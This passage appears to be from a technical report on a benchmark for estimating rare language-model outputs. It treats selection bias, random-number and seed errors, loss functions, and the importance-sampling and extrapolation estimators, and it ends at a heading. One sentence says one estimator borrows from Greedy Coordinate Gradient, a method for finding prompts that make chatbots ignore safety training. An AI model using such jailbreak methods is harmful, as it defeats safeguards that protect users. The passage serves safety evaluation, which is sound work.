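| Hits | Reference probability | Targets | Share | Largest relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
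| 5–19 | $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ to $4.4 \times 10^{-9}$ | 1,310 | 22% | 45% |
| 20–49 | $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 718 | 12% | 22% |
| 50–199 | $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ to $4.6 \times 10^{-8}$ | 977 | 16% | 14% |
| 200–1,999 | $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1,382 | 23% | 7% |
| 2,000 or more | $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 1,539 | 26% | 2% |

Targets with fewer than 20 hits make up 23% of the targets for the 1-layer model, 21% for the 2-layer model and 22% for the 4-layer model. If the targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only 15% would have so few hits. The actual share is higher because Wu and Hilton picked targets at random from all the tokens in the range, and more of those tokens lie near its rare end.

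Yang and colleagues criticise these references for relying on sparse hits with high variance, which is fair for the rarest targets but not for the benchmark as a whole. About half of the references have a standard error of 7% or less, which hardly matters when the estimators being tested are often wrong by a factor of ten. For the rarest targets, an estimator could be exactly right and still appear to be off by a factor of two, though this may not change how the estimators rank.

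Longer runs would fix most of the problem. If they were 20 times as long, a target that now has five hits would have about 100. By the earlier cost estimate, runs of that length for all 24 pairs of model and distribution would take one accelerator about four months and cost around $8,000. A free alternative is to keep the existing runs and raise the lower limit of the range to $2.3 \times 10^{-8}$, so that every target has at least 100 hits. But this would remove more than a third of the targets, including all those with probabilities near one in a billion.

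## Errors that a larger sample does not remove

The standard error measures only random sampling error. It assumes that the researchers chose their events before they saw the counts, that the computer's random numbers behave as if they were truly random, and that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. If one of these assumptions fails, the error bar stays just as small. For example, AIcrowd gives a noise floor of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ for the contest's official references, which is the average variance of one sample divided by the billion samples used for each reference. Doubling the number of samples would halve this figure but leave any bias in the references unchanged.

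### Selection at the cut-off

A token needs at least five hits to pass the $10^{-9}$ cut-off in Wu and Hilton's benchmark, and the same hits determine its reference value. Of two tokens with the same true probability, the one that gets more hits by chance is more likely to be included, and those extra hits also raise its reference value.

Take a token that should get two hits on average. Its chance of getting five or more is

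$$1 - e^{-2}\left(1 + 2 + \frac{2^2}{2} + \frac{2^3}{6} + \frac{2^4}{24}\right) \approx 5.3\%$$

If the token is included, its reference is at least 2.5 times too high. For a token with a mean of $\lambda$ hits, the average count among the runs that include it is $\lambda \Pr[K \geq 4]/\Pr[K \geq 5]$. Dividing this by $\lambda$ gives the last column of the table.

| True probability | Average hits | Chance of getting in | Average reference ÷ true value, if it gets in |
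|---|---|---|---|
| $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$ | 1 | 0.4% | 5.2 |
| $4.7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 2 | 5.3% | 2.7 |
| $7.0 \times 10^{-10}$ | 3 | 18% | 1.9 |
| $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$ | 4.29 | 43% | 1.45 |
| $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$ | 7 | 83% | 1.11 |
| $2.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | 10 | 97% | 1.02 |

A token with a probability of exactly $10^{-9}$ is excluded 57% of the time. A longer run helps only if the cut-off stays at $10^{-9}$. If researchers use the extra samples to reach rarer events and again accept five hits, they will overstate those lower probabilities in the same way.

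The table might suggest that the references near the cut-off are too high on average, but this depends on how many rarer tokens lie below it. Tokens that deserve eight hits and get five are also in the benchmark, and their references are too low. To find the balance, let $N_k$ be the average number of tokens with $k$ hits. Multiplying the Poisson probability of $k$ hits by $\lambda$ gives $k+1$ times the probability of $k+1$ hits. Adding this up over all tokens gives

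$$\text{average true mean of tokens with } k \text{ hits} = \frac{(k+1)\,N_{k+1}}{N_k}$$

This is the Good–Turing formula. If every factor of ten in probability contains the same number of tokens, $N_k$ is proportional to $1/k$ and the formula gives exactly $k$, so lucky and unlucky tokens cancel out. If each factor of ten contains ten times as many tokens as the one above it, tokens with five hits have a true mean of 4, so their references are 25% too high. If the tokens are evenly spread above $10^{-9}$ and none lie below it, the true mean is about 6.5, so the references are too low.

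The benchmark is close to the balanced case. Parulekar and Liu's counts of targets with 5–19 and 20–49 hits fit an $N_k$ proportional to about $1/k^{1.12}$. By the formula, targets with five hits then have a true mean of about 4.9 hits, so their references are about 2% too high on average. This estimate assumes that $N_k$ varies smoothly within each range, and it averages over all 24 pairs of model and distribution, so the error could be larger for a single pair. Individual references can still be far off. By the same calculation, roughly 160 of the 5,926 targets have true probabilities below $10^{-9}$.

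Raising the cut-off weakens the effect but does not remove it. Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparisons using only targets with at least 20 hits. This removed the noisiest references, but the same effect occurs at the new cut-off. A token with an expected count of 15 hits gets at least 20 hits 12% of the time, and its reference probability is then at least a third too high.

Splitting the sample removes the bias. Researchers choose the targets from the hits in one half of the run and take the reference values from the other half. Luck in the first half does not affect the second, so the second half gives an unbiased value for every token chosen. These values are less accurate because they rest on fewer hits. In half of the benchmark's run, a token with probability $10^{-9}$ gets 2.1 hits on average, and no hits 12% of the time. Researchers have to keep the targets with no hits, because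 dropping them would be another selection by luck. A second run of full size avoids the loss of accuracy, and by the earlier estimate it would cost about $400 for all 24 pairs.

Researchers can split a finished run in half even if they have only the total tallies, by tossing a fair coin to assign each hit to one of the halves. For a Poisson count, this produces two independent counts, each with half the original mean. The split must also include tokens with three or four hits in total, since three hits in one half are enough for a measured probability above $10^{-9}$.

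### Random numbers that are too coarse

To pick a token at random, a program usually starts from a number $u$ that should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In single precision, the common 32-bit number format, $u$ often comes in steps of $2^{-24}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so it can take only about 16.8 million values.

One way to use $u$ is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each token and as long as its probability, and to pick the token whose stretch contains $u$. In the earlier example, "sofa" had a probability of 1.5 in a billion after "The sky is", so its stretch is about 1/40 as long as one step. This causes an error that drawing more samples does not remove. If "sofa" comes first in the vocabulary, its stretch contains the value 0, and the program picks it about 40 times too often. If it comes last, its stretch lies above the highest possible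 value of $u$, and the program never picks it.

Another way is the Gumbel-max trick. The program draws a separate $u_i$ for every token $i$, computes

$$\log \pi_i - \log(-\log u_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest result. With exact numbers, this picks each token with probability $\pi_i$. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, found that single precision breaks it. The largest value of $u_i$ below 1 is $1 - 2^{-24}$, so the random part of the score can never exceed 16.6. In 64-bit precision the limit is 36.7. The logarithm of the probability of "sofa" is −20.3, so in single precision its score can never rise above −3.7. It wins only if both "blue" and "grey" score even lower, which almost never happens.

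Zheng and colleagues derive the distorted probabilities exactly for random scores with such a ceiling. For the rarest token in a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, their formula reduces to

$$\pi' \approx \pi \exp\left(-\frac{1/\pi - K}{2^{24}}\right)$$

With 48,262 tokens, a probability of $10^{-6}$ comes out about 6% too low and one of $10^{-7}$ about 45% too low, while a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ effectively never appears. The formula accounts for the missing top values of $u$ but not for the steps between the remaining values. Including the steps roughly halves the first two errors, but the third token still effectively never appears.

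The fault was discovered in masked diffusion models, which start from a text of blanks and fill them in over many steps. The more steps these models took, the lower, and so better, their generative perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another model. But the text also became repetitive, and one sample produced with 50,000 steps consisted largely of the word "lane". To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues changed only the code that draws the tokens and generated eight texts with each version. With 32-bit draws, the perplexity was 31 and the entropy, a measure of the variety of tokens, was 5.17. With 64-bit draws, they were 126 and 5.66. When they gave the 64-bit draws the same ceiling as the 32-bit ones, the results fell back to 29 and 5.12, which is good evidence that the ceiling was the cause. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 64-bit draws for its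 masked diffusion models for this reason.

Ordinary language models often sample tokens with PyTorch's torch.multinomial, which also relies on the Gumbel-max trick. Zheng and colleagues found no notable problem when a model generates one token at a time in single precision. This is reassuring about the quality of ordinary text but weak evidence about rare events, because perplexity and entropy would hardly change if every token with a probability near $10^{-9}$ disappeared.

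This error affects Wu and Hilton's benchmark much less, because the benchmark draws only the inputs at random and always takes the highest-scoring output. An output with a probability of $10^{-9}$ can depend on several fairly common input tokens, and two draws with 16.8 million possible values each already allow about $3 \times 10^{14}$ combinations. With the first method of drawing, the steps cause a relative change of at most about $2^{-24}/p$ in an input token's probability $p$, which is 0.006% for a token with a probability of one in a thousand and 0.3% even if all 48,262 tokens are equally likely. The error could be large only for an output that depends on an extremely rare input token. Wu and Hilton do not specify how they generated their random numbers, so a large error remains possible, but nothing in their results suggests one.

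Researchers can test the drawing code without running the model. They give it a made-up list of probabilities from $10^{-3}$ down to $10^{-9}$, draw a few hundred billion times, and compare the observed frequencies with the list. If the frequencies of the rare entries are wrong, the obvious fix is to use 64-bit random numbers, but the generator must also make the extra bits random.

### Repeated seeds

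A random-number generator computes its output from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. A run of four billion samples usually consists of many separate jobs. If two jobs start from the same seed, they draw the same inputs and find the same hits.

Suppose someone divides $2^{32}$ samples among 64 jobs and forgets to change the seed between jobs. The run then contains only 67 million different draws. An event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ has a 6.5% chance of appearing among them. If it appears once, the program counts it 64 times and reports a probability of $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, which is 15 times too high. The usual formula gives a relative standard error of $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 12.5%.

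Choosing seeds at random is safe enough. If a run uses a million batches of 4,096 inputs and each batch gets a random 32-bit seed, about 128 pairs of batches will share a seed, which affects roughly one input in 4,000. The danger comes from jobs that all use the same default seed or restart the same numbered list of seeds.

Complete repetition of the inputs shows up in the tallies. If every input occurs 64 times, every tally is a multiple of 64, so no token has between 1 and 63 hits. The 1,310 targets with 5–19 hits therefore show that Wu and Hilton's runs did not repeat all their inputs 20 or more times. A run that used every input twice would have only even tallies, which anyone with the full list could quickly check. Partial repetition leaves no such pattern, so detecting it takes a second run.

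### Arithmetic and near-ties

The benchmark treats the highest-scoring token as a fixed property of the model and the input, but it can also depend on how the chip does the arithmetic. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. In single precision, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because rounding removes the 1. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Each logit is the result of many thousands of additions, and their order can depend on the chip, the software version and the number of inputs that the program processes together (the batch size). These tiny differences can change which token scores highest when the top two logits are nearly equal.

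The number format matters more than the order. Single precision represents numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of about two millionths. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for running large models, the steps in this range are 0.125. Two tokens with logits of 20.01 and 20.04 therefore get the same score, and which one is chosen depends on how the program breaks ties. If it always takes the token earlier in the vocabulary, the bias is the same in every sample.

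How much this changes a reference depends on how many inputs have the target narrowly winning or losing. As a simple model, suppose that the number of inputs on which the target leads by at least a given margin falls tenfold each time the margin grows by one logit, including negative margins, where the target narrowly loses. An error that always raises the target's logit by $\delta$ then multiplies its probability by $10^{\delta}$.

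| Error in the target's lead | Same error on every input | Random error of this typical size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.002% | less than 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 2.7% |

Random rounding errors matter less because they turn some misses into hits and some hits into misses. These changes don't fully cancel, because a rare target has more narrow misses than narrow hits. Rare outputs therefore look slightly more common than they would with exact arithmetic.

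If the benchmark's runs used single precision throughout, errors of this kind were probably negligible beside the sampling error, even for the most common targets. The size of the model's download file suggests that its weights are 32-bit numbers, so single precision would be a natural choice. But Wu and Hilton do not state which precision they used, and a program can convert the weights to a shorter format before running the model. Errors of a few percent would then matter for the 1,539 targets with at least 2,000 hits, whose standard errors are at most about 2%. They would still be hard to notice for a target with five hits.

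A reference therefore describes a particular implementation of a model. A reference that is correct for the bfloat16 version can be wrong for the 32-bit one. If researchers run an estimator in a different number format from the one used for the reference, they may count the difference between the implementations as the estimator's error.

To measure the effect, researchers can replay selected inputs in 64-bit arithmetic and with several batch sizes. The 1,310 rarest targets have only about 13,000 hits in total, and replaying them would take well under a minute on one accelerator even if 64-bit arithmetic were a hundred times slower. Replaying hits reveals false hits but not missed ones, so the program should also save inputs on which the target lost by a very small margin. It can recreate unsaved inputs from the seeds.

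### What a second run can reveal

Rerunning the job with the same seeds tests whether the arithmetic is reproducible. If any tally differs, the chip or the software does not always give the same answer. Changing the batch size or the number format while keeping the inputs fixed shows how much each affects the tallies.

Running it with new seeds tests the sampling. If a token gets $k_1$ hits in the first run and $k_2$ in the second, and both counts follow the Poisson distribution with the same mean, then

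$$\frac{(k_1 - k_2)^2}{k_1 + k_2}$$

averages 1. The benchmark has 3,898 targets with at least 50 hits, where selection at the cut-off hardly matters. Over that many targets, the average should lie within about 0.05 of 1. If a tenth of the inputs in each run came in identical pairs, it would rise to about 1.1, which is more than four standard errors too high. An average near zero would be just as suspicious, because it would mean that the second run had reused the seeds of the first.

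Rerunning with a new seed does not reveal errors caused by coarse random numbers, because both runs have the same error and their results agree. Detecting this error requires a second run with a different generator or 64-bit draws.

The second run also has to measure the reference again. Parulekar and Liu ran their estimator and QLD five times on each of 264 targets and found that variation between runs made up at most 1.2% of the variance of the errors on a logarithmic scale. This shows that the estimators are stable, but every run used the same reference values, so repeating the runs could not reveal a fault in those values. Local tests in AIcrowd's contest do not isolate such faults either, because a new seed changes the networks along with the references.

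## Scoring a cheap estimate against the reference

Each estimator produces one estimate per target, so it gives up to 256 estimates for each pair of model and distribution. Researchers score each estimate against its reference with a loss function, where lower is better, and average the losses over the targets. In the loss formulas below, $p$ is the reference probability and $q$ is the estimate, as in Wu and Hilton. The earlier error formulas used $q$ for the true probability.

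### Why squared error fails

The most common loss, squared error $(p-q)^2$, is unsuitable for probabilities that span four orders of magnitude, because the most likely targets dominate the average. Overestimating a probability of $10^{-5}$ by 10% gives a loss of $10^{-12}$, while overestimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ by a factor of 100 gives a loss of only about $10^{-14}$. An estimator could return zero for every target with probability below $10^{-7}$ and its average loss would hardly change.

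Dividing the error by the reference before squaring it gives $(q/p-1)^2$, which treats rare and common targets alike but can penalize overestimates far more than underestimates. Yang and colleagues point out that an estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 81 and one a hundred times too high gets 9,801, while no underestimate can get more than 1. An estimator that always returned zero would therefore score better than one that was always 2.5 times too high, even though underestimates are the more serious error in a safety test.

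Yang and colleagues also found this measure unstable for importance sampling, because the average depends on whether one of the method's occasional enormous overestimates occurred during the test. They instead repeat each estimate many times and report how close 95% of the estimates come to the reference, in orders of magnitude. Their budget of 64,000 responses per estimator and event allows 125 estimates from 512 responses each. Their measure shows how reliable an estimator is on one event, whereas Wu and Hilton's benchmark averages over many events.

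### The Itakura–Saito loss

Wu and Hilton use a formula that goes back to work by Itakura and Saito on telephone speech in 1968:

$$D(p,q) = \frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

The loss is zero when the estimate equals the reference and positive otherwise. It depends only on the ratio $p/q$, so an estimate ten times too low has the same loss at $10^{-5}$ as at $10^{-9}$. For an estimate ten times too low, $p/q = 10$ and the loss is $10 - 2.30 - 1 = 6.70$. For an estimate ten times too high, $p/q = 0.1$ and the loss is $0.1 + 2.30 - 1 = 1.40$.

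The table compares this with squared error in log space, $(\ln p - \ln q)^2$, which Wu and Hilton report as a second measure.

| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | Squared error in log space | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times too low | 992 | 47.7 | 1.00 |
| 100 times too low | 94.4 | 21.2 | 0.98 |
| 10 times too low | 6.70 | 5.30 | 0.81 |
| 2 times too low | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
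| 2 times too high | 0.19 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 10 times too high | 1.40 | 5.30 | 81 |
| 100 times too high | 3.62 | 21.2 | 9,801 |
| 1,000 times too high | 5.91 | 47.7 | 998,001 |

For large errors, the Itakura–Saito loss grows in proportion to the size of an underestimate but only with the logarithm of an overestimate. A few severe underestimates can therefore dominate the average loss. Among 256 targets, a single estimate 1,000 times too low adds almost 4 to the average, more than the entire average loss if every estimate were 100 times too high.

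### Proper scoring rules

Wu and Hilton also chose this loss because it is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster who is unsure of a probability minimizes expected loss by reporting the average of its possible values. Suppose the evidence makes $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ equally likely. Their average is about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which gives the correct expected number of failures in a billion uses, about 5,000.

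To see that the Itakura–Saito loss is proper, take its expected value over the possible values of $p$. The part that depends on the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p]}{q} + \ln q$$

which is lowest at $q = \mathbb{E}[p]$. Squared error in log space is lowest at the average of the logarithms instead. In the example this gives $10^{-7}$, or 100 failures in a billion uses, so the forecaster would do best by reporting a risk 50 times too low. Its advantage is that it treats an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor equally.

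The same calculation provides a baseline loss, and an estimator is informative only if its loss is lower. The baseline comes from giving every target the same value, and the best such value is the average of the references. For targets spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, that average is $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, and the average Itakura–Saito loss is about 2.4. Wu and Hilton use the best constant as a stand-in for brute-force sampling on the small budget, and its measured loss is similar, averaging 2.5 to 2.6.

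### Estimates of zero and the fitted curve

Importance sampling returns exactly zero if none of its samples is a hit. The ratio $p/q$ is then infinite, which makes the loss infinite for that target and for the average. Squared error in log space is also infinite in this case.

Wu and Hilton therefore pass each raw estimate $x$ through a curve before scoring it:

$$x \mapsto a x^c + b$$

The constant $a$ multiplies every estimate by the same factor, and $c$ stretches or compresses their spread on a logarithmic scale. The constant $b$ sets a floor. For example, with $a = c = 1$ and $b = 10^{-8}$, an estimate of zero becomes $10^{-8}$, but an estimate of $10^{-5}$ rises by only 0.1%. For each method and input distribution, Wu and Hilton fit the three constants twice, once to minimise each of the two losses.

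A curve scored on the same targets it was fitted to would look too good, so the evaluation uses leave-one-out cross-validation. The curve is fitted to all the targets but one, then applied to the remaining target, and the loss is recorded. This is repeated for every target, so a target's own reference never influences its adjusted estimate.

Parulekar and Liu object that the curve requires the references of the rare targets. A real user would not have them, since they are what the estimator is supposed to provide. Any score needs references to compare with the estimates, but here they also change the estimates. For example, an estimator that is always exactly ten times too low has a loss of 6.70 without the curve and zero with it, because $a = 10$ corrects the error completely. Gaussian Logit Difference, one of Wu and Hilton's methods, cannot give any estimate without references, because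 its formula has four constants that must be fitted to them. The formula turns the average gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and the spread of that gap, into a probability.

The curve is easier to justify when it is used to compare new methods. Every method gets a similar adjustment, and three constants fitted to 255 other targets can contain little information about any particular one. The adjusted score measures how well an estimator distinguishes rare targets from less rare ones. A user could also fit such a curve to more common events, whose probabilities take little compute to measure, but Wu and Hilton did not test whether it would still hold for events thousands of times rarer.

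Even with one target left out, the curve moves worthless estimates into the right range, because the other references all lie between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The adjusted losses are therefore a poor guide to how far off an estimator's raw output would be.

### Tuning and held-back distributions

References also helped shape the estimators before the final test. Wu and Hilton tuned an importance sampling setting called the temperature on tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, trying values from 0.2 to 5. A lower temperature favours promising inputs more strongly.

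The objection to the curve does not apply here, because a user could also measure such probabilities. Parulekar and Liu make the same argument for their own estimator, whose main design choices they made using tokens in this range.

But the best temperature for these tokens may not be the best for a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$. Wu and Hilton expect that tuning on more and rarer tokens would moderately improve their importance sampling results. One method's best temperature on the 4-layer model with hex inputs was 5, the highest they tried, so a higher value might have worked better.

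Wu and Hilton found qualitatively the same results on the four input distributions held back for the final test as on the four used in development. But they tuned temperatures and fitted curves separately for every distribution, including the held-back ones, so the split tests the design of the methods and not whether the fitted constants carry over to new inputs. Parulekar and Liu used the same split for their estimator after the results on the held-back distributions were public, which makes it a weaker safeguard against overfitting.

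### A loss that is finite at zero

To score estimates of zero without a fitted curve, Parulekar and Liu propose the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. It adds up a cost along the line from the reference to the estimate:

$$B_\varepsilon(p,q) = \int_p^q (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The loss integrates a penalty over the points $t$ between the reference and the estimate. The penalty at $t$ is its distance from the reference multiplied by the weight $(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$. The weight is highest near zero, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it rise more steeply. Because the weight is larger below the reference than above it, $\alpha$ controls how much more an underestimate is penalized than an overestimate of the same size. With $\varepsilon = 0$, setting $\alpha = 0$ gives half the squared error and $\alpha = 2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

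To stop common targets from dominating the average, Parulekar and Liu multiply each target's loss by $p^{\alpha-2-\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the result depends only on the ratio of estimate to reference. At $\alpha = 1.5$, being wrong by a factor of $m$ then costs the same in either direction:

$$2\left(\sqrt{m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} - 2\right)$$

This is 2.96 for a factor of ten. At $\alpha = 2$, an estimate ten times too low is penalized 4.8 times as much as one ten times too high. At $\alpha = 4$, which is within the range that Parulekar and Liu suggest for catastrophic-risk audits, it is penalized 1,750 times as much.

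The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite by capping the weight at $\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$. Without it, the weight would rise so steeply near zero that an estimate of zero would have infinite loss for any $\alpha \geq 1$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, Parulekar and Liu use $\varepsilon = 3.5 \times 10^{-12}$, which by their bound lowers the loss for errors of up to a factor of ten by at most 5%.

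The value of $\varepsilon$ also determines the loss when an estimator returns zero. At $\alpha = 1.5$, that loss is about 30 for a target with probability $10^{-9}$ and 3,400 for one with probability $10^{-5}$. At $\alpha = 2$, where Parulekar and Liu use $\varepsilon = 3.3 \times 10^{-13}$, the losses are about 3,000 and 30 million. If an estimator often returns zero, its average loss therefore depends mostly on which targets it missed and on the choice of $\varepsilon$. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the losses of such methods fall steeply as $\varepsilon$ grows. The SPB loss answers the objection to the curve because it does not change the estimates, but it still needs an arbitrary constant to handle zeros.

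The last setting, $\gamma$, gives rarer events more weight. At $\gamma = 1$, a target with probability $10^{-9}$ counts 10,000 times as much as a target with probability $10^{-5}$ and the same relative error. This weighting makes sense if the rarest failures matter most, but the rarest targets also have the least precise references.

### The noise floor

Because the references are inexact, even a perfect estimator has a positive loss. Suppose it returns the true probability, so that $q$ now stands for both the estimate and the truth, and the reference is $p = K/M$, with $K$ hits in $M$ samples. Write the ratio $p/q$ as $1+\delta$. For small $\delta$, $\ln(1+\delta) \approx \delta - \delta^2/2$, so the Itakura–Saito loss is

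$$(1+\delta) - \ln(1+\delta) - 1 \approx \frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

The relative error $\delta$ has a mean of zero and a variance of about $1/(Mq)$, the square of the relative standard error. The expected loss of a perfect estimator, called the noise floor, is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[D] \approx \frac{1}{2Mq}$$

With $2^{32}$ samples, the noise floor of this loss is 0.12 at a probability of $10^{-9}$, 0.012 at $10^{-8}$ and 0.0012 at $10^{-7}$. An estimate 1.6 times too low would have a loss of about 0.12 against an exact reference. The noise floor for squared error in log space is about twice as high.

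The formula is an approximation, but a good one even at a probability of $10^{-9}$, where a calculation from the Poisson probabilities, excluding runs without hits, gives 0.125. The formula also ignores how targets are selected. For a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ that passes the five-hit cut-off, a perfect estimator's expected loss is 0.10. For a token that is expected to get two hits but passes the cut-off by luck, the expected loss is 0.72, almost three times the 0.25 that the formula gives.

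Noise in the references need not change which estimator comes out ahead. Let $\theta$ be the true probability and $q$ any estimate. As long as the reference is right on average, and again leaving aside runs without hits,

$$\mathbb{E}[D(p,q)] = D(\theta,q) + \big(\ln\theta - \mathbb{E}[\ln p]\big)$$

The term in brackets is the noise floor. It does not depend on the estimate, so noise adds the same amount to every estimator's expected loss and does not change how the estimators rank.

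Economists reached the same result for forecasts of an asset's volatility, meaning how strongly its price fluctuates. Volatility cannot be observed directly, so they compare forecasts with a noisy substitute such as the squared daily return. Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, worked out which losses still rank forecasts correctly on average when the substitute is unbiased. Squared error and the Itakura–Saito loss, which economists call quasi-likelihood loss, both do. Other losses can favour the wrong forecast. For example, if returns are normally distributed, taking the squared error between square roots favours a forecast of only 64% of the true variance.

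According to *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (Wang, An and Zhu, 2021), Patton also proved that the Itakura–Saito loss is the only loss with this property that depends solely on the ratio. This rules out squared error in log space. For a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$, that loss is lowest on average for an estimate about 11% too low. It also rules out the weighted SPB loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0$, because the noisy reference also determines the weight. A reference that is too low by chance gets extra weight, so the average loss is again lowest for an estimate that is too low, this time by about 12%. The bias shrinks to about 1% at $10^{-8}$, so it can matter only when two estimators are nearly tied.

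Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, found that two losses that both withstand noise can still produce completely contradictory rankings. The choice of loss therefore still has to reflect which errors matter.

The guarantee also holds only on average, and Wang and colleagues warn that a comparison on limited data can easily come out wrong. Suppose a token has a probability of $10^{-9}$, and one estimator gives exactly that value while another gives 1.5 times the true value. The second estimator has the lower Itakura–Saito loss if the token gets six or more hits in the reference run, which happens 26% of the time. If the second estimator instead gives ten times the true value, it has the lower loss only about 0.5% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of targets makes a wrong ranking much less likely, unless a few noisy targets dominate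 the average.

A positive $\gamma$ brings the benchmark closer to that situation. If the targets are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale within each range of hit counts, setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the 22% of targets with fewer than 20 hits about 80% of the total weight. It also raises the weighted average noise floor from about 0.016 to about 0.06.

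## What the comparisons found, and whether noise in the references changes it

Wu and Hilton (2024) ranked their two importance sampling methods above their two activation extrapolation methods. Parulekar and Liu later scored three of these four methods against the same reference probabilities, and importance sampling came last. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in how the two papers turn estimates into scores. Noise in the references contributes almost nothing to it, although one check can give the opposite impression.

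### Importance sampling: ITGIS and MHIS

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution $r$ that favours the target token, then weights each hit to correct for this. If an input $x$ has probability $p(x)$ under the original distribution, the estimate from $n$ draws is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_j)}{r(x_j)}\,\mathbb{1}[x_j \text{ is a hit}]$$

Suppose the target comes first only when two particular tokens appear at two particular positions, and each appears in its position once in 30,000 inputs. This has a probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$. If the new distribution raises both chances to 1 in 10, one draw in 100 is a hit, and each hit has a weight of $(1/3{,}000)^2$, or $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$. The average over all draws is still $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$, but 65,536 draws now contain about 655 hits instead of none.

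The difficulty lies in finding a good $r$. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position of the input separately:

$$r_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right)$$

The score $s_i(x_i)$ estimates how much the target's logit would rise if the token $x_i$ stood at position $i$. The program computes it from the gradient, treating each token's effect as linear, and averages it over inputs drawn from $r$. Since the scores and $r$ depend on each other, the program has to compute them together. ARC notes that this formula gives the best trade-off between a high average score and closeness to the original distribution, where a higher temperature $T$ keeps $r$ closer to the original.

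ITGIS works poorly when tokens matter only in combination. ARC's example is a model that gives the target a high logit only if the last two input tokens are the same. No token is promising by itself at either position, so scoring each position separately cannot identify the matching pairs.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input at once, using the target's logit $M_t(x)$:

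$$r(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right)$$

This distribution does favour matching pairs, but a program cannot draw from it directly. MHIS uses a random walk through the space of inputs instead:

1. Pick a random position in the current input $x$.
2. Use the gradient to propose a replacement token that is likely to raise the target's logit, which gives a new input $x'$.
3. Move to $x'$ with probability $\min\!\left(1, \frac{r(x')\,\phi(x \mid x')}{r(x)\,\phi(x' \mid x)}\right)$, where $\phi(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ from $x$. Otherwise stay at $x$.
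4. Repeat.

Over a long walk, the rule in the third step makes each input appear with a frequency proportional to $r(x)$. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that make a chatbot ignore its safety training. Successive inputs differ in at most one token, so 65,536 steps of the walk provide much less information than 65,536 independent draws.

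### Activation extrapolation: GLD and QLD

Unlike importance sampling, activation extrapolation can give a positive estimate without any hits. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), which Wu and Hilton included as a simple baseline, measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit on each sampled input. It then fits a normal distribution to these gaps and uses it to calculate the probability that the gap is zero or less.

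The result depends heavily on the fit. If the target trails by 18 on average with a standard deviation of 3, it has to rise six standard deviations above its average to catch up, which has a probability of $10^{-9}$. With a standard deviation of 3.3, the probability is about 25 times higher. The normal curve can also have the wrong shape so far from the data. Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula, based on the height of the normal curve, that approximates the tail probability well.

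Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses more of the information inside the model. It takes the list of 512 numbers from which the model computes its logits and proceeds as follows:

1. Record this list for $n$ sampled inputs, and rescale the lists so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Statisticians call this whitening.
2. Find the shortest vector in the rescaled space that makes the target come first. If the lists followed a normal distribution, this would be the most likely way for the event to happen.
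3. Split every list into a part along the direction of that vector and a remainder.
4. Combine each of the $n$ parts with each of the $n$ remainders, and report the share of the $n^2$ combinations in which the target comes first.

For any given remainder, the parts that produce the target form a single interval, so the program can sort the parts once and look up how many fall inside that interval, instead of checking all 4.3 billion combinations one by one.

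The last step assumes that the parts and remainders are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated, which is weaker. Suppose that 100 of the 65,536 inputs have a part that favours the target, 100 other inputs have a remainder that favours it, and the target comes first only when both the part and the remainder favour it. QLD counts $100 \times 100$ hits among $2^{32}$ combinations, a probability of $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$. But if the favourable parts come only from inputs that look like code and the favourable remainders only from inputs in capital letters, there may be no real input with both. Increasing $n$ makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this error. Wu and Hilton attribute a plateau in QLD's performance to the independence assumption.

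### GA-AMLS

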